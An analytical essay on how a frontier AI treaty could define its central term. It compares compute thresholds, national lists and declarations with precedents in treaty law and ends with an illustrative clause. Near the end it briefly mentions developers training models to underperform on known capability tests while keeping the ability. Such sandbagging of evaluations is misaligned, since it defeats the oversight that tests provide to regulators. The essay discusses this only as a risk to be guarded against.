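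The United States and China have discussed AI directly several times. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. In September the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control".

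Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, so other governments have no text they can use to work out which systems it covers.

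## What would happen if each state declared its own definition of frontier AI?

No government has yet had to declare what "frontier AI system" means in a treaty, so only an invented case can show how such declarations might work. Existing research offers limited help because most proposals for new international AI institutions omit any detailed analysis of treaty design, as Villalobos and Maas found in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*.

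### A hypothetical treaty with four parties

Under the hypothetical treaty, a developer may not release a "frontier AI system" until an outside body has tested it and the developer's government has notified the other parties. The treaty does not define the term, mention reservations or create a court.

Such a treaty could plausibly require testing before release. The article republished by GCSP calls this the strongest point of agreement among governments on AI. It cites the American framework for early government access, Shanghai AI Lab's requirement to test for extreme risks before release, and the Emirati company G42's policy of increasing scrutiny as a model's capabilities cross set thresholds.

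Four states join the treaty:

- A declares that it understands the term to mean a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- B declares that the term means the systems on a list kept by its technology ministry.
- C declares that it has no frontier AI systems.
- D declares nothing.

The declarations by A, B and C follow the three types that states used for national minorities: criteria, lists and denials. D, like Finland, never made a declaration.

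Suppose developers are about to release three models. A large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. An efficient model is equally capable but took only 4 × 10²⁵. Both can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. The third is a modified version of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. One company trained the original with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations before the treaty existed, and a small firm has since trained it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The modified model is as good as the other two at attacking power grids but worse at most other tasks.

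The grid shows how each state's declaration would apply to each model if the model's developer were in that state, going only by the declaration's wording. B's ministry has listed the large and efficient models because their developers told it about them, but it has never heard of the small firm.

| Model | A: above 10²⁶ | B: ministry's list | C: "none" | D: no declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
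| Large (3 × 10²⁶) | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered, as one of the best models of the moment |
| Efficient (4 × 10²⁵) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered, for the same reason |
| Modified (1.2 × 10²⁶, then 2 × 10²⁴) | Covered only if the original training counts | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear, because it matches the best models at only one task |

None of the models gets the same answer in all four states. A's threshold also separates two models that can do the same damage.

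A's wording leaves unclear whether the small firm has to count the modified model's original training. If it does, its total is 1.22 × 10²⁶ and the treaty applies, but a student who made a trivial change to the same open-weight model would also have to get it tested. If the firm counts only its own work, its total is a fiftieth of the threshold, so the treaty does not apply. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids this choice by setting a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, a tenth of its limit for new ones. The small firm's own work is twenty times that limit.

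B's list has a different weakness. The duty to test applies before release, when a model may still be secret, so a developer can stay off the list by not telling the ministry about its model.

### The same treaty two years later

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the central estimate from the previous section. Suppose also that the computation needed for further training falls at the same rate and that no state changes its declaration. After two years, other developers can use an eighth of the computation to build models as capable as the original three.

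| New model with the same abilities as | A: above 10²⁶ | B: ministry's list | C: "none" | D: no declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large model (3.75 × 10²⁵) | Not covered | Covered only if the ministry has added it | Not covered | Doubtful, because better models now exist |
| The efficient model (5 × 10²⁴) | Not covered | Covered only if the ministry has added it | Not covered | Doubtful, for the same reason |
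| The modified model (1.5 × 10²⁵, then 2.5 × 10²³) | Not covered, whichever training counts | Covered only if the ministry has added it | Not covered | Probably not covered |

A's column depends little on the exact rate of progress. At the central rate, a developer could match the large model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations after about 13 months. Even at the slowest rate in the estimate, one halving every 14 months, matching it would take 9.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years.

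The treaty would still have some effect, since A and D would cover newer and stronger models. But models that nobody had to test would now have the ability to attack power grids, which was a reason to test the original models. D's position is the most debatable, because the new models would not count if "frontier" means only the best models at the time.

C's declaration may also have become false. A company in C that could never have afforded 3 × 10²⁶ operations might be able to afford 5 × 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if dangerous capabilities come to require less computation, more actors can violate an agreement, and inspectors have smaller facilities to find.

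### What the declarations would do in law

A state's actual duties may differ from the wording of its declaration. State A's threshold is the hardest to classify, because it is a reservation only if the treaty already covered the efficient model. The treaty probably did cover it if "frontier AI" has its ordinary meaning.

A could reply that it only "understands" the term this way, and that its reading is a common one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ operations as a standard that has emerged for additional scrutiny. But it also calls compute thresholds a proxy for capabilities and risks, which suggests that they help identify frontier systems rather than define them. If A's statement is an interpretation and the treaty covers the efficient model, A must still have that model tested.

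If the statement is a reservation, it would probably be valid at first. A does not need to name a particular article. Frowein and Bank point out that states often exclude a whole category from a treaty, as the United Kingdom did with soldiers and prisoners when it ratified a United Nations human rights treaty in 1976. A's threshold is clear, and the treaty would still cover the largest models.

Two years later the same reservation excludes much more, though A has not changed its wording. The ILC Guide has no specific rule for this and only recommends that states review their reservations periodically and consider withdrawing those that no longer serve their purpose. After two years, the other parties' twelve months for objecting would also be over. Italy raised a similar difficulty in the General Assembly's legal committee. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 20th meeting*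 (2010), its delegate said that a state might realise only after some time that a reservation was impermissible, and saw some merit in allowing late objections in such cases.

B's declaration is the weakest in law. B accepts no reading but its own, so under the test from the continental shelf case its statement is probably a reservation. It would also be too vague to be valid, since nobody can judge a list that a ministry may rewrite. The guideline on domestic law (3.1.5.5) would not help B much, because it concerns specific rules already in force when a state makes its reservation, and even those must not affect an essential element of the treaty. Each time the ministry removed a model from the list, B would also be widening its reservation, and any other party could block that change.

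B would therefore probably be bound by the whole treaty without its list. It might reject that result and announce that it had never agreed to join on those terms. In the 2010 debate, Portugal and Egypt both opposed the presumption that a state remains a party when its reservation is invalid. B could avoid the vagueness by attaching a fixed, dated list to its declaration, but the list would soon be out of date.

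C's statement is best read as describing its situation when it joins. Frowein and Bank thought it might seem odd for a state to ratify the Minorities Convention while declaring that it had no minorities to protect. They argued that if such a declaration excluded every legal effect of the treaty, it would contradict the ratification and could hardly count as a reservation. C's position is less strange, because it will receive notices about other countries' models and so has a practical reason to join. But if a company in C later develops a frontier AI system, C will have the same duties as the other parties.

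State D has to apply the treaty's own meaning, whatever that is, so it may have the widest duties of the four states and the least guidance on how to carry them out. It can still declare an interpretation at any time.

### The case for declarations

The best argument for declarations is that they could bring in states that would otherwise stay out. If A hosts several leading developers and will not accept a treaty without its own threshold, the choice is between testing only A's largest models and testing none of its models.

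Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why governments might want the freedom to set their own definitions. Their assessment of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other policy areas, and a state that has given up too much control is more likely to break the agreement. Finke is writing about how states might relax a limit on training, but the reasoning also applies to definitions. It only partly supports A, because Finke ranks sovereignty second to accuracy among the things a condition for relaxing the limit needs. Accuracy means how well the condition tracks the real risk, and in the hypothetical case, A's threshold stops tracking the ability to attack power grids after about a year.

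Declarations also make disagreements public. If A applied its threshold without declaring it, D would expect notices about efficient models and might take their absence to mean that A had no such models. Once A declares its threshold, D knows which models A will not report, and can ask A for more information or watch for those models itself. When the United Kingdom ratified, other governments had no such warning about its definition of "national minority". Some declarations would tell D more than others. A's gives a figure, but B's refers to a list, which helps D only if B publishes it.

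A few declarations might also be enough to settle the term's meaning in practice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* noted in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If the two or three governments that host those companies declared the same threshold, their declarations would cover most of the releases that matter. These governments could start from the figures near 10²⁶ that several national laws and drafts already use.

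According to the GCSP article, the Strategic Foresight Group says governments must review its proposed international band as algorithms improve and use it only for four extreme risks. These are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control.

Eight NATO members set a precedent for such convergence by declaring nearly the same reading of Additional Protocol I. But those states were allies with a shared nuclear strategy, while the leading AI powers are rivals. Researchers have not converged either. In the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, strict limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Governments may find it easier to agree on a figure, because most have considered milder duties than a ban.

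Another advantage is that a government can update its declaration without amending the treaty. If A's threshold were a reservation, the rules would favour safety by making the threshold easier to lower than to raise. A could lower it to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years without the other parties' consent, because this would partly withdraw the reservation. If A wanted to raise it to 10²⁷, a single party could block the change.

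Some governments would dislike this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* explains that the 10²⁶ threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. To keep covering the same dangerous abilities, however, the threshold has to fall. If A's statement were only an interpretation, A could move the threshold in either direction.

### The case against declarations

Developers could exploit the differences between declarations. A company in D that has built the efficient model must have it tested, but it could set up a subsidiary in A and release the model from there without a test. Because the duty applies to release and not to training, the company would not have to move its chips or most of its staff. A training limit would be harder to escape this way, since even the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to figures Finke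 cites.

D could partly defend itself by requiring tests for any model that companies sell to its residents, wherever the developer is. But this would not work well for an open-weight model that people in D can download from a server in C. It is unclear how many companies would move just to avoid a test, since they also care about investors, customers and access to chips. Even so, the threat of leaving might persuade D's government to declare a higher threshold.

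Governments could also narrow their definitions in response to one another's declarations. If B learns that A will release efficient models without notice, B may see no reason to test its own developers' equivalent models and may remove them from its list. Each government could call its step a reasonable response to the one before, and the treaty would cover fewer models each time.

The order in which countries reach a capability makes this more likely. Finke assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If A leads B by the same gap, seven months of progress at the central rate nearly halves the computation B needs to reach a capability A already has. If A's leading developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer in B could match it seven months later with about 8 × 10²⁵, provided it had access to the same improvements in method. If B had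 copied A's threshold, A would have to give notice of its model but B would not, although the two models were equally capable. The leading country therefore has a reason to distrust a shared compute threshold, even one it proposed.

States that declare late have an advantage over those that declare early. D could wait until a company on its territory was ready to release the efficient model, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and then declare that it understood the term to begin at 5 × 10²⁵. A reservation made this late would fail if any other party objected, so D would call its declaration an interpretation, which it can make at any time. The other parties could reply that it was a reservation, but the treaty has no court to decide, and the company could release the model within days.

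A had to choose its threshold before it knew which companies would benefit, but D could choose after seeing A's figure and its own company's model. Spain also made its formal statement on minorities late, but it had no similar commercial reason to wait.

### How AI systems differ from minorities

Governments had little reason to dispute one another's definitions of "national minority", because each definition mainly affected people inside the country that declared it. But if one state's definition of frontier AI leaves out an efficient model, somebody could use that model to attack a power grid in another state.

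Governments would therefore have more reason to object to one another's definitions of frontier AI than to definitions of "national minority", which drew almost no objections. Their response would probably be closer to the protests against Pakistan's declaration on the terrorist bombings convention, although those protests did not change Pakistan's position.

Very few states would host the developers of leading models. Denmark's narrow definition left the convention's protection in Germany or Czechia unchanged, whereas a narrow definition from A might exclude half of the world's leading models. Most of the other parties would only receive notices and would have no company to protect, so they would probably prefer a broad definition, but no number of broad declarations could make up for the models that A left out. The small number of hosts makes one bad declaration more harmful, but it also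 makes agreement easier because fewer governments have to give way.

Just as importantly, a definition of frontier AI can become outdated much faster than a definition of a national minority. Throughout the Advisory Committee's long dispute with Denmark, the country's German minority has remained a recognisable group. In the hypothetical case, A's threshold stops covering models as capable as the original large one after about 13 months, barely longer than the 12 months that other parties have to object to a reservation. Patient discussion, which has sometimes led governments to widen their practice on minorities, would be too slow.

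Reciprocity could put some pressure on governments to avoid narrow definitions, which it cannot do under the Minorities Convention. If A's threshold were a valid reservation, D would still have to notify B and C about models at or below 10²⁶ operations but would no longer have to notify A, so A's narrow definition would entitle it to less information.

The duty to test is different, because D cannot test a model for B and C while leaving it untested for A. A would lose some notices but still benefit from D's tests. If A's developers were well ahead, losing the notices might matter little to A.

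States' declarations on frontier AI would probably be clearer than those on national minorities, even if they differed more from state to state and went out of date sooner. An official can compare a model's training compute with 10²⁶ operations far more easily than decide whether a family's ties to a country are "longstanding".

### Would every party have to accept a reservation?

The usual rules on reservations may not apply to a treaty with only a few parties. Under Article 20(2) of the Vienna Convention, a reservation needs every party's acceptance if applying the whole treaty between all of them is "an essential condition of the consent of each one". An interpreter decides this from the limited number of negotiating states and the treaty's object and purpose.

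This is what remains of an older, stricter system. Pellet explains that under the traditional rule of unanimity, a state with a reservation could not claim to be a party unless all the others had accepted it. Article 20(2) has the same effect. If A's threshold were a reservation and D objected to it, A would be outside the treaty altogether, including in its relations with B and C. Under the ordinary rules, A would usually remain in the treaty despite D's objection. In both cases, silence for twelve months would count as acceptance.

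There is a good argument for requiring unanimity in the hypothetical case. D may have agreed to delay its own developers' releases only because it expected A, B and C to do the same. If one of them can release equally dangerous models without a test, D's developers still face delays, but D gets little of the safety. The four-party treaty is also small enough to meet the requirement of a limited number.

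However, all four states agreed to leave the central term undefined. A government that considered uniform application essential would probably have insisted on a definition, so it is hard to argue afterwards that each state's consent depended on uniformity. This objection leaves the result in doubt even with four parties.

A larger treaty would be less likely to meet the test. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, which would have more than thirty parties, and a treaty open to all United Nations members could have 193. Only a few of those states would host leading developers, but Article 20(2) refers to the number of negotiating states.

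In the 2010 debate, the Czech Republic suggested that the emphasis of the unanimity rule had moved from the number of parties to treaties "the integrity of which must be ensured". That reading would help a state that wanted unanimity in a larger AI treaty, but both Article 20(2) and the matching guideline still mention the limited number of states. Even if unanimity did not apply, an interpreter deciding whether a reservation was compatible with the treaty would have to consider how far the parties' duties depended on one another.

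Unanimity would also give governments another reason to call their statements interpretations, because Article 20(2) covers only reservations. A wrote "understands", so it would argue that its statement needed nobody's acceptance. If D's veto succeeded anyway, the result might be worse than A's narrow definition. A was willing to have the large model tested, but outside the treaty it would have no duty to test any model.

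## Which treaty designs would hold a definition steadier?

The four states in the hypothetical treaty could each choose a meaning for "frontier AI system" because the treaty gave nobody else that task. Some existing treaties give the task to the negotiators, to a vote of the parties or to a committee, and others limit what a state may declare. Each design has a drawback, usually delay or fewer members.

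### Understandings agreed during the negotiations

ENMOD, a convention that opened for signature in 1977, prohibits hostile uses of "environmental modification techniques", such as triggering an earthquake or redirecting a cyclone. It applies only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and harm another party, but it does not define those words. In April 1976, after several delegations had asked what they meant, the American delegate told the negotiating committee how the United States read them. The committee then agreed on very similar wording for everyone. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987) reprints the result:

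- "widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres;
- "long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season;
- "severe" means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

The committee put these understandings in its report to the General Assembly, not in the treaty itself, so their legal status is open to argument. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN's disarmament office, calls them "an integral part" of the convention but also says they are not incorporated into it. An interpreter could count them as part of the treaty's context or only as drafting history. Governments have relied on them anyway, and the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, uses them to explain the treaty's criteria.

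Argentina told the committee in 1976 that it could not accept the draft, partly because of the understandings. But when it joined in 1987, it declared that it read the treaty according to the agreed definitions, which brought it closer to the other parties.

The United Nations' official treaty record, *Convention sur l'interdiction d'utiliser des techniques de modification de l'environnement*, contains two other declarations. Türkiye, which signed in 1977 but has never ratified, declared that the three terms needed a clear definition and that it would interpret them itself until they had one. South Korea declared in 1986 that the treaty covers deliberate changes to rivers, for example to cause floods. The list of examples in the understandings is expressly incomplete, so South Korea's reading adds to it without contradicting it. The record shows no objection.

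This design makes a definition hard to change. ENMOD's parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992, and could not agree on removing the three terms. Ten favourable replies would have been enough to call a third, but the UN received fewer. The definitions have lasted almost fifty years partly because nobody had to apply them to a new technology, since states never developed weapons that cause earthquakes or cyclones. Negotiators could not expect a definition of frontier AI to last that long without having to be applied to new technology.

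### How long a joint definition can take

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks run by consensus, so any government can hold up a text. To make progress without a definition, delegations have used a "working characterisation", a description that lets them discuss rules while leaving the final wording open. Recent drafts have described, roughly, a weapon system that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. Delegations have also argued over whether to include the word "lethal".

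Under a working characterisation, a government that wants to leave out one of its own weapons has to persuade the other governments, whereas under the Minorities Convention a government could simply declare that a minority did not count.

In November 2023 governments asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an agreement and report to a conference in 2026, without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. Even if the group meets that schedule, the elements alone will have taken about 12 years from the start of the talks. The drafters of the Minorities Convention needed less than ten months in 1994, after giving up on a definition.

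The United States and Russia also resisted binding rules, so the definition was only one cause of the delay and may not have been the main one. ENMOD went much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1975, and the General Assembly approved the treaty 16 months later. A joint definition need not take long if the leading powers agree on what to restrict.

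### Annexes that the parties can change

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. The convention's schedules list particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. They do not define chemical weapons, according to the *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty. A poison missing from the schedules is still illegal as a weapon.

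The convention's *Article XV* lets the parties change the schedules much more easily than the treaty itself. An ordinary amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. A change to the schedules passes if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. It normally binds all parties 180 days after the organisation's head announces it. One government's objection can delay a change but cannot veto it, because the decision then goes to the conference of all parties, which decides by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

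The parties first changed the schedules after attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in March 2018. The Soviet Union had developed Novichok agents decades earlier, but the schedules did not list the one used in Salisbury. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals, and the council recommended this in January 2019, according to the decisions reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

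According to CBW Events (2019), Russia objected in April, and Burundi objected the same day to the council's decision on a rival Russian proposal. Russia then revised its proposal. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position on the proposal it had opposed after other states accepted its additions. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

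Without the objection, the first change could have taken effect around October 2019, so the dispute delayed it by roughly eight months. The delay did less harm than it might have because Novichok was already illegal as a weapon under the general definition.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) relies more heavily on its annexes. It defines a "controlled substance" as one that an annex lists. The parties can "adjust" the amount and timing of cuts to substances already listed. They try for consensus first. If that fails, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. An adopted adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it.

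The parties have used this power often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original protocol required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting gases, by the end of the 1990s. Within five years the parties had agreed that developed countries would end all but essential uses by 1996.

Adding a new substance is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties had to amend the protocol in 2016 to add HFCs, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, as the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016) records. A frontier AI treaty could make the same distinction. Moving a compute threshold resembles an adjustment, while replacing compute with another measure, such as perplexity, is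 closer to adding a substance.

Both procedures are quick for treaties but slow compared with the pace of AI development. The table assumes that the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the central estimate used earlier.

| Procedure | Time from proposal to effect | Gain in training efficiency meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, if nobody had objected in 2019 | About 12 months | 2.8 times |
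| Chemical schedules, as it happened | Almost 20 months | 5.5 times |
| Ozone adjustment, normal minimum | 12 months | 2.8 times |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a much faster procedure. The head of a new international agency could change compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it. The council would have 15 members and a quorum of ten, and would decide by a majority of those voting, so six governments could keep a new threshold in force for every party. But this also means that a company or a powerful state would need to win over only a few governments to control the threshold.

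Some treaties let a state opt out of annex changes in advance. Under the Minamata Convention on mercury, a party can declare that an amendment to an annex will bind it only if it ratifies that amendment. Türkiye has made this declaration, according to the Minamata Convention's *Türkiye*. If several large parties to an AI treaty did the same, the treaty's parties could soon be applying different versions of the same annex.

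### Guidance from a committee of the parties

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime dates from 2001 and had 84 parties as of October 2026, according to the Council of Europe. It defines a "computer system" as any device, or group of connected devices, that processes data automatically by running a program. Smartphones and tablets became common only later, and it was not obvious that the definition covered phones.

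The committee of the parties dealt with this without changing the treaty. At its first meeting, in March 2006, it agreed that the definition covered newer devices such as multifunctional mobile phones. In December 2012 it restated that agreement and also named smartphones and tablets, in the first of the Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019). By November 2025 it had adopted 14 notes, on subjects such as botnets, ransomware and election interference, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025).

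The committee usually decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the votes cast. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Rules of Procedure* (2026) require unanimity for a guidance note because it represents "the common understanding of the parties". If it does, it can count as a subsequent agreement on what the treaty means, which one state's declaration cannot do. But a majority of delegations is enough for a quorum, so the committee could adopt a note unanimously while many parties were absent.

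This method suits a broad definition that needs only occasional confirmation. Few governments had a reason to argue that a smartphone was not a computer. But a note on whether a particular AI model was a frontier system could cost the developer's country money, and that country could block the note on its own.

### No reservations, but some declarations

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention limits what states can say when they join. Article 309 prohibits reservations unless another article expressly permits them. Article 310, quoted in the United Nations' *Declarations and statements*, allows declarations that do not purport to exclude or modify the treaty's legal effect for the state making them.

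The ban protects the text, but states still disagree about what it means. Brazil, Bangladesh and Cape Verde have declared that foreign navies need a coastal state's consent to hold military exercises in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and other resources. Other states, including Germany and the Netherlands, have declared the opposite. UNCLOS Debate's *Article 310 declarations from states regarding the permissibility of foreign military activities* presents these statements as evidence of how much interpretations vary.

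A court could settle what a disputed term means, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has an unusually strong system of courts and tribunals. But Article 298 lets a state exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, so the parties can keep one of their most serious disagreements about the treaty's meaning out of court.

A ban on reservations also forces governments to accept the whole treaty or stay out. The United States objected to the convention's rules on deep-seabed mining and could not join without accepting them. It has never become a party, even though negotiators substantially changed those rules in 1994. If the United States stayed out of a frontier AI treaty for the same reason, the treaty would not cover many of the leading developers.

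### Lists that the treaty asks for

The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, in force since 1998, combines a common definition with national lists. Article 1 covers languages that differ from the official language and have traditionally been used in a state's territory by a group of its nationals smaller than the rest of the population. It excludes dialects and migrants' languages. The general principles in Part II apply to every language that meets this definition, whether or not the government has named it.

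When a state ratifies the charter, it names the languages that will receive more detailed protection under Part III and chooses at least 35 commitments for each, on matters such as schools, courts and broadcasting. It can add languages or commitments later. The United Kingdom chose Part III for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Irish, but applied only Part II to Cornish when it recognised that language. Other governments can see exactly what the UK has promised for each language.

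States can therefore choose how strong their duties are, but not the treaty's whole scope. A government can still argue that a particular language does not meet Article 1, and the charter has no court to overrule it. Despite the charter's flexibility, France, which signed in 1999, has not ratified it because its Constitutional Council found parts of it incompatible with the constitution.

### A mixed design for frontier AI

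A frontier AI treaty could combine a common minimum definition with declarations that can only widen it, an annex that the parties review regularly, and a body that rules on doubtful cases. The following clause is illustrative and does not come from any treaty or proposal.

> **Illustrative clause: Frontier AI systems**
>
> 1. A "frontier AI system" is any AI system that reaches a capability level set out in Part A of the Annex.
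> 2. The Parties shall presume that a system is a frontier AI system if its training, including all earlier and later training, took more operations than the number in Part B. The Technical Panel may find otherwise. A system below that number is still a frontier AI system if it meets paragraph 1.
> 3. No Party may make a reservation to this Article. A Party may declare that it will apply this treaty to additional systems, and may withdraw that declaration on twelve months' notice.
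> 4. The Parties shall review the Annex every six months. They may change it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the Parties listed in Part C (those where the leading developers are based) and a majority of the other Parties. A change binds every Party after 30 days. If a review ends without a decision on the number in Part B, that number falls by 40 per cent.
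> 5. Any Party may ask the Technical Panel whether a system is a frontier AI system. The Panel shall rule within 30 days, and no Party may allow the system's release before then. The ruling binds every Party unless the Parties overturn it by the vote in paragraph 4.

Paragraph 1 uses fixed levels of capability, so a dangerous model stays covered by the treaty when a better one appears. Part A might include the ability to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Nobody can measure that before a model exists, so paragraph 2 adds a numerical threshold that developers can check before training. As with the chemical schedules, a model below the threshold can still fall within the definition. The panel would have to exempt trivial changes to large open-weight models as a group to avoid ruling on each one.

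Paragraph 3 lets a state use a declaration only to add to its own duties, which existing law readily allows. Parties would still have different rules, but only above a common minimum. A developer that moved to another member country could escape the extra duties but not the basic ones.

The 40 per cent reduction in paragraph 4 comes from the estimate used in the table above, in which the required computation falls by about that much every six months. Four reviews without a decision would lower the number from 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the one-eighth of its starting value that two years of progress would require. If efficiency improved at the fastest rate in the estimate, the number would still be too high, and the parties would have to vote for a larger cut.

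Under this clause, state A in the hypothetical case could no longer exclude the efficient model by declaring a threshold of 10²⁶. State B's ministry could add models to its own list but could not keep others off the treaty's list. State C's claim to have no frontier systems would have no legal effect if a company there built one. State D could not wait for its own company's model and then declare a threshold just above it.

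### What the mixed design would cost

The most serious drawback is that A might not join. It would have to give up its own threshold, accept rulings from a panel it did not control and risk losing votes. The double majority in paragraph 4 partly protects countries with leading developers, because they can block a change as a group, but not individually. With only two or three such countries, each would watch the others closely. Governments would probably also ask for a national security exemption like the one in the AI Convention, which could remove some of the most dangerous systems from the treaty.

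Deadlock normally benefits governments that want a loose threshold. The automatic reduction deals with slow votes by making deadlock benefit those that want a strict one instead. If the parties failed to agree for five years, the threshold would fall to about 6 × 10²³ operations, well below what training DeepSeek-R1 took, and the presumption would cover many ordinary models. The panel would be overwhelmed with requests to clear them. Negotiators could set a minimum that the threshold could not fall below without a vote, but they would have to agree on that figure too.

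Companies could also influence the panel that judged their models. The people best qualified to assess a frontier model often work for a frontier developer, used to work for one or hope to. The treaty could bar recent employees, require members to disclose their investments and prevent them from ruling on models from their own country. Each rule would shrink an already small pool of experts. A panel without enough expertise would depend on developers' own test results, which would also give companies influence over its decisions.

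Developers could also try to game the capability tests, for instance by training a model to do badly on the known questions while keeping the underlying ability. Secret tests would make this harder, but other governments might not trust results they could not check, a difficulty the United States already faces with its classified threshold. The panel could publish the capability levels and a description of its methods, and keep the questions secret but let experts from several countries inspect them.

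Giving parties different duties under the same definition might win back some of the governments this design would lose. The Montreal Protocol applies one list of substances to everyone but gives developing countries more time to phase them out. An AI treaty could let a reluctant government begin with notification and add outside testing after a year or two. Other parties would get less safety from that government at first, but every member would still notify them about the same kinds of model.
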